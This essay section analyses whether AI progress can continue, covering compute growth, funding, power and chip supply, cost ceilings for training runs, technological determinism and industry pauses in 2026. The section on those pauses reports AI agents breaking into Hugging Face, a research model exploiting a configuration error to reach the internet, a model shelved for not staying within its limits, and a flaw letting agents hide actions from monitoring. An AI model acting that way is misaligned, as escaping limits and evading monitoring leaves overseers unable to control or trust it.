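The index rises in a straight line because the inputs behind it grow exponentially. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that better methods reduce the training compute needed for a given capability about sixfold each year. Training compute itself has grown about fivefold a year. Together, they are equivalent to multiplying compute by 30 every year with no change in methods. If the index rises with the logarithm of this effective compute, each tenfold increase brings

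14 / log₁₀(30) ≈ 9.5 points

This makes it possible to estimate roughly what would happen if either input slowed down.

| Growth in training compute | Growth in efficiency | Points gained per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times a year | 6 times a year | 14 |
| 2.5 times a year | 6 times a year | 11 |
| 5 times a year | None | 7 |
| None | 6 times a year | 7 |
| None | None | 0 |

The calculation is simplified. Recent gains also came from the compute models use when answering, and training compute doesn't grow fivefold with every model, as GPT-5 shows. The fourth row is probably too optimistic, because researchers need compute to develop and test new methods.

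Progress can therefore be steady even as returns diminish. Gaining 14 points a year for three years would take 27,000 times the starting effective compute (30 × 30 × 30), and nearly all of that increase would come in the third year. There is no evidence in the index's history that the gains must stop at a particular score, or that they would continue without these increases in effective compute.

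Part of the recent pace of progress may also be temporary. Popst argued in an Alignment Forum comment that developers have been rapidly expanding methods that are much more expensive to scale but started from a very low base. Ord made the same point about reinforcement learning, which can't grow faster than the training budget for long.

The timing fits that explanation poorly. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* dates the start of faster growth in time horizons to February or March 2024, months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that Epoch's faster trend also began early that year, when people were saying that pretraining had hit a wall. These dates are imprecise because they come from fitting two straight lines to a few models. If expanding reinforcement learning did cause much of the acceleration,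 the yearly gain could shrink even if total spending kept growing at its present rate.

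## Can the money, the compute or the will to continue fail?

Training compute for leading models has been growing about fivefold a year. The argument's fifth premise is that somebody will keep paying for this growth and that suppliers can deliver it. Both have happened so far, but each further year at that rate requires far more money and hardware than the last.

### Who is paying?

A few large technology companies build most of the data centres, which they use themselves or rent to AI developers. In February 2026, Amazon planned to spend $200 billion on capital projects that year, Alphabet up to $185 billion and Meta up to $135 billion, as Ma (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*. After their first-quarter results, those three and Microsoft planned to spend about $725 billion in total, 77% more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft,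 Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026).

Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, told Dwarkesh Patel in August that the whole industry's spending would be a little over $1 trillion in 2026 (*Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*). His firm's model projects $11 trillion of spending from 2024 to 2029, with about $6 trillion from the companies' own cash and $5 trillion from borrowing. These are an analyst's spoken estimates, but he also said that Google, Amazon and Meta, which paid for the earlier growth out of their profits, already spend all their spare cash on it and borrow more. The fifth premise therefore depends increasingly on lenders, who may want higher interest or have better uses for their money.

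The developers' own revenue has grown quickly too. OpenAI's was running at nearly $70 billion a year in September, according to Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026), which relied on unnamed sources. Anthropic's had passed $65 billion a year by the end of July, according to a single unnamed source in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). Both figures are unaudited. They are also annual projections from a short recent period, so they can overstate a company's revenue for the full year.

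Together they come to $135 billion, less than a fifth of what the four large companies planned to spend. The comparison is rough, because a data centre lasts 15 to 20 years and those companies have other uses for theirs. Still, much of the construction depends on future sales.

The developers' finances look stronger than they did a year ago. Dylan Patel said Anthropic became profitable in the second quarter. He estimated it had earned as much as $50 million a year from each megawatt of computing power, which typically costs $10 million to $15 million a year to rent. A company with that margin can pay for training out of sales. But the margin depends on the company having a better model than its competitors, because anyone can rent chips and sell access to an open-weight model.

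Funding for AI research dried up several times between the 1970s and the 1990s, in periods known as AI winters. *But won't we run out of data*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that this won't happen again because public funders paid for AI then and got few results, whereas private investors now pay for products that earn money. That is a good reason to expect AI companies to survive a slump in investment, but they could still be unable to increase their spending several-fold every year.

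### A forecast that is wrong by a year

Building or reserving a data centre takes one to two years, so a developer has to order compute before it knows what its customers will pay. Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel in February that this could ruin even a company that was right about the technology. Anthropic's revenue was then about $10 billion a year and had been growing tenfold annually, a rate that would bring it to $1 trillion in two more years.

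Suppose Anthropic had ordered $1 trillion of compute a year, expecting its revenue to grow tenfold annually. If revenue grew only fivefold a year, it would reach $250 billion, leaving the company $750 billion short. If tenfold growth resumed after a year's delay, revenue would be only $100 billion when payment was due. According to Ma, Amodei said that even $800 billion in revenue would not save the company.

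Dario Amodei thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses" might be only one or two years away. He was less sure how soon it would bring in trillions of dollars, and said that could take up to five more years. A new medicine, for example, would still have to be tested and manufactured, and drug companies would keep some of the profit. So someone can accept most of the digitisation argument and still have good reason to spend less than it seems to justify.

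Over the next few months, Anthropic turned out to have ordered too little compute rather than too much. If the reported figures are right, its revenue grew more than sixfold by the end of July, much faster than a rate of tenfold a year. Dylan Patel said that Elon Musk's company SpaceX, which had built data centres without first finding customers, was then able to rent compute to Anthropic and Google for $25 million to $40 million per megawatt. Ordering too little cost Anthropic money but did not threaten its existence, which helps explain why Amodei preferred that risk.

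### Power stations, memory chips and mirrors

Even a developer with unlimited money would have to wait for equipment. Dylan Patel expects the world to add about 30 gigawatts of AI computing in 2026, 50 in 2027, 70 in 2028 and 90 to 100 in 2029. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Each new data centre needs a grid connection or its own generators, and someone has to order the turbines for those generators well before the chips arrive. Turbines are scarce enough that some people have bought them just to resell them.

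Local governments can also refuse data centres. Patel said that New York was banning them, that Texas had moratoriums, and that Ohio was trying to make builders pay the property taxes of everyone living nearby.

Memory chips are another limit. According to figures Patel gave in an earlier interview, a gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips requires 170,000 wafers of memory (a wafer is the disc of silicon that a factory cuts into chips). Seventy gigawatts would require almost 12 million wafers. Memory companies have been raising their prices quickly.

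Of the limits he described, the hardest to overcome is the supply of machines that print the finest circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, using mirrors from the German company Carl Zeiss, and he expects ASML to be producing about 100 a year by 2030.

Dwarkesh Patel doubted that such a small part of the supply chain could hold up the rest. By his estimate, $6 billion of factory equipment can produce another gigawatt of chips every year, and each gigawatt earns about $100 billion a year, so he thought somebody should pay for more mirrors. Dylan Patel agreed that $10 billion for Zeiss would help, but he didn't expect anyone to provide it in 2026, 2027 or 2028. Suppliers at the far end of a supply chain are slow to hear about higher demand, and they have been slow to believe it.

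On his figures, the electrical power drawn by newly installed chips grows by 40% from 2027 to 2028. He also said that the chips installed in 2026 do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation. If that improvement took two years, the amount of new compute would grow by a factor of 2.4 to 3.1 a year, close to the 2.5 that Epoch AI measured for chip sales.

The largest training runs can grow faster than chip sales only until they use all of a developer's chips. Patel said that pretraining Anthropic's Mythos model took under 200 megawatts, or about a tenth of the company's computing power. If runs grow fivefold a year and the company's compute grows 2.5-fold, that share doubles every year, and a single run would need all of Anthropic's compute after about 3.3 years, leaving none for experiments or customers.

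### How long can compute grow fivefold a year?

The same figures give a rough date at which cost becomes the limit. Pretraining Mythos took up to 200 megawatts for about two months. At $13 million per megawatt per year, the middle of Patel's range, that comes to

200 × $13 million × 2/12 ≈ $430 million

If training compute grows by a factor g each year and chips do h times as much work per watt, the cost of a run grows by g/h. The number of years until it reaches a ceiling is

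t = ln(ceiling / starting cost) / ln(g/h)

With g = 5 and a ceiling of $100 billion, the answer depends on how fast chips improve. *But won't we run out of data* says that leading hardware has become 40% more energy-efficient each year, so h is 1.4 and the cost rises about 3.6-fold annually. That gives

t = ln(231) / ln(3.57) ≈ 4.3 years

| Most that anyone will pay for one run | No improvement in chips | 40% more work per watt each year | Twice as much work per watt each year |
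|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 2.0 years | 2.5 years | 3.4 years |
| $100 billion | 3.4 years | 4.3 years | 5.9 years |
| $1 trillion | 4.8 years | 6.1 years | 8.5 years |

A training run would cost $100 billion by about mid-2030, counting from early 2026. That is a seventh of what the four large companies planned to spend in 2026, so a company might well pay it. But a two-month run at that cost would need 46 gigawatts, nearly as much as Patel expects the world to add in 2027. Spreading the run over a year would cut the power needed to under 8 gigawatts.

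A tenfold increase in the budget adds less than two years in the middle column. At $25 million per megawatt, the run would reach the ceiling six months sooner. Patel also estimates that leading developers use about five times as much compute for research as for developing finished models. If the $100 billion had to cover both, it would run out 1.4 years sooner.

Progress would slow but continue after reaching a ceiling, because better chips would still increase compute by 40% a year on the same budget. By the simplified calculation used earlier for Epoch's index, the yearly gain would fall from 14 points to about 9 if methods kept improving at their present rate. So the present pace could plausibly end around 2030 for lack of money or power, even if no investor lost faith in AI.

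### Can something else always take over?

Supporters of the argument often reply that a shortage of one input won't matter for long, because developers will replace it or find a method that needs less of it. For instance, developers might pay experts when web text runs short, or use more compute when the model answers questions if pretraining becomes too expensive.

*But won't we run out of data* applies this reply to data, power and funding. People learn from far less data than AI models need, and a human body runs on about 100 watts, so a shortage of data or power isn't a fundamental obstacle to intelligence. Running out of data would therefore slow developers down only until they invented more efficient methods, and they now have highly paid researchers and hundreds of billions of dollars a year to help them do so. The page also says that AI techniques might hit some sort of wall.

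The page gives no estimate of how long it would take to invent those methods, and we can't work it out from the human example. Brains were just as efficient during the AI winters, and birds showed that flight was possible for thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane.

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, does try to estimate the wait. He addresses people who think AI needs a new paradigm, meaning an advance as basic as the transformer or deep learning, before it can match people. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb for someone who knows only how long a wait has lasted so far, which is to expect about as long again. In its simplest form, if the last such advance was T years ago, the chance that the next arrives within x years is

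x / (T + x)

The transformer appeared nine years ago, and Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010. His estimates fit the first two columns of results in this table, and the last column comes from the same formula.

| Size of advance needed | Years since the last one | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As big as the transformer | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
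| As big as deep learning | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

Alexander reasonably emphasises the 25% column, because a one-in-four chance within three to five years is enough to make AI an urgent concern. But the rule gives the same chance of waiting more than 27 years for another advance as big as the transformer. He thinks the wait will be shorter, because there are many more researchers than there used to be and AI systems will soon help them. The estimate is also based on only one past advance of each size, and the next big advance may not be the one AI needs.

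He goes further and argues that companies have no reason to risk a new paradigm while language models keep improving, so many proposals remain untried. If scaling stopped working, he expects only "a few months of confusion" while the companies tested them, after which progress would resume at its old rate. This can be true only if somebody has already had the right idea and tests would show its worth within months. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *Foom and doom 1* sees "no compelling reason" to expect a much better paradigm within five or ten years, unless language models find it. The commenter points out that neuroscience is an old field and hasn't supplied one.

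The claim about pace depends heavily on how long each interruption lasts. Suppose AI repeatedly gains 14 points a year for three years, then stalls until someone finds a substitute for whatever ran out. The average gain is about 13 points a year if each search takes three months, 7 if it takes three years, and 3.5 if it takes nine years.

Substitution can be fast or slow. Reasoning models arrived in 2024, a few months before GPT-4.5 showed that a larger pretraining run had brought little improvement, so developers hardly had to wait. But roboticists still have no good substitute for recordings of objects being handled. Substitution seems quick when the alternative already exists in a laboratory and runs on the same chips. It is slower when people have to collect something from the physical world, and Zeiss's mirrors may be the slowest case.

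### Was AI bound to be invented?

These limits all concern whether people can continue. Some writers say that people have no real choice about whether to continue. This is a form of technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own logic and human decisions do little to change where it leads.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the fullest case that AI progress is inevitable in *The future of AI is already written*. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but these "will only delay the inevitable". They argue that each invention depends on earlier ones, so the order of discovery is largely fixed. Once the earlier steps are in place, somebody will take the next, and competition will force everyone else to follow.

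Their main evidence is simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process that factories still use to make aluminium. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each ran a jet engine in 1937 without knowing of the other's work. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The sociologist Robert Merton thought that multiple discoveries were the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries made only once were the exceptions to explain. Barnett and colleagues add that the Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than 10,000 years apart, both had irrigation, street grids, tax officials and standing armies.

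This is good evidence that no single inventor is indispensable. If OpenAI had never existed, another company would probably have trained something like GPT-3 within a few years. But a list of inventions that people made twice can't show how many possible inventions nobody made. It is also weak evidence about whether investors will keep paying. Barnett and colleagues estimate that the compute for a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. The compute was available because customers had spent years buying Nvidia's chips. Their example supports the conditional claim that progress follows if the money comes.

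Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, criticises the essay in *Technocalvinism*, a title that compares it to John Calvin's doctrine that God has already decided who will be saved. Drago points out that the peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but never on carts, although the Maya built excellent roads, and that builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years. He also argues that the AI boom came from choices that were not obviously profitable. Google published its transformer research, donors who expected no return funded OpenAI as a non-profit, and OpenAI released ChatGPT although most of its staff doubted it.

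The example of the wheel is weaker evidence about AI than about carts. An isolated society can neglect an invention for centuries, but today's AI companies watch each other closely, and one company holding back does not stop the rest. The choices Drago lists could easily have sped up or delayed AI's arrival, perhaps by a lot, but they don't show that people could have prevented it.

Drago's best objection is that nothing could disprove the theory. Whenever people do without a technology, Barnett and colleagues can say that it offered no decisive advantage or that not enough time has passed. They say both about human cloning, which they think would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive edge. The theory would be easier to test if they said in advance which technologies count as decisive and how long a delay would disprove it. Drago also thinks it odd to recruit engineers for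 something inevitable, but this objection fails because Barnett and colleagues say that people can choose to speed it up.

Critics on LessWrong disagree about how much of the outcome is fixed. In *Human agency at stake*, senyakk responds to a colleague who believes that a few people at decisive moments can greatly change the course of history. For example, in 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be false, and so may have prevented a nuclear war. senyakk argues that automation will come regardless, barring a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war, but that people can still decide who owns it and who benefits.

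An "inevitable" development may still take a very long time, as one of senyakk's own examples shows. Cornelius Drebbel built a navigable submarine in 1620, and almost two centuries passed before anyone used one in combat. An investor or a government can't use a theory that allows for such a long gap to work out what to expect by 2040.

### Technologies that people held back

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts collected cases of technological restraint in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Biologists organised a moratorium on early experiments that combined DNA from different species, then replaced it with guidelines that banned some of the experiments. Her list also includes nuclear power, fracking,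 genetically modified food and gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population. She gives particular weight to the genetic modification of people because it would be economically valuable, yet many countries barely pursue it, even without an explicit agreement.

Barnett and colleagues say nuclear power is easy to give up because coal, gas and dams also produce electricity, whereas nuclear weapons had no substitute and several countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. They also list bans that failed. Smugglers carried Britain's machine designs abroad in the early 19th century, and American controls on encryption software collapsed within five years in the 1990s.

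Most of Grace's cases are delays, or restraint in some countries but not others. But they show that a delay can last for decades even when a technology would save many lives. Cloning and human genetic modification come closest to complete restraint, but both are slow to bring returns and many people find them repugnant. AI is already earning its developers billions of dollars, so it is closer to the cases where restraint failed.

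The comparison with encryption is misleading when it comes to training, however. Anyone could copy encryption software and run it on an ordinary computer. Anyone can do the same with an open-weight model, though running a large one takes more hardware. But training a better model takes a data centre that draws as much power as a town, full of chips made with machines from a single Dutch company. Governments that wanted to stop such training could at least identify the facilities and suppliers it depends on.

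### The pauses of 2026

AI developers paused some of their own work several times in 2026. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on models it intended to release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. OpenAI started that run on 28 August. Anthropic said the same month, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks.

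OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted systems, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

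OpenAI's two pauses totalled 25 days. Even if they had stopped all AI progress, which they didn't come close to doing, Epoch's index would have been only about one point lower.

OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within the limits it was given, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). It launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so its customers waited at most seven weeks longer than planned for a new model.

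The leaders of these companies also asked for a slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on how fast to proceed, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the first. Altman agreed and promised to match that commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Neither promised to train fewer or smaller models.

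The US government declined to slow AI development. Donald Trump said he would never "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a voluntary, legally non-binding accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

A determinist can read all this as confirmation. The companies said they were worried, their competitors kept going, and training resumed as soon as the immediate problem was fixed. Dylan Patel observed in August that a developer that holds back its best model earns less from each megawatt as rivals catch up, and so can buy less compute. Barnett and colleagues describe this kind of pressure.

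But OpenAI meant to resume training after each of these pauses, and no government ordered it not to. The pauses show that companies can interrupt training when they want to, and that in 2026 they didn't want to for long. Trump refused, but a later president could decide differently. Some researchers have proposed a permanent legal limit on the computation used to train any one model. No country has tried this, so the events of 2026 don't show whether it would work.

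The pauses did not settle whether it was safe to continue. On 22 October METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times. Another incident could easily cause another pause, and a serious incident could change what voters and governments will allow.

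The best evidence that a government can restrict AI comes from the limits the United States has placed on China. Patel estimates that China was adding 30% to 35% of the world's compute in 2022 and now adds less than 10%. He attributes this partly to American export controls and partly to Chinese investors' greater caution about start-ups. Yet Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of only about seven months. Restricting compute has so far slowed Chinese developers without stopping them, but they have been able to copy published methods and learn from American models' answers. If governments restricted all developers at once, none would have a leader to copy, and the delay might be much longer.
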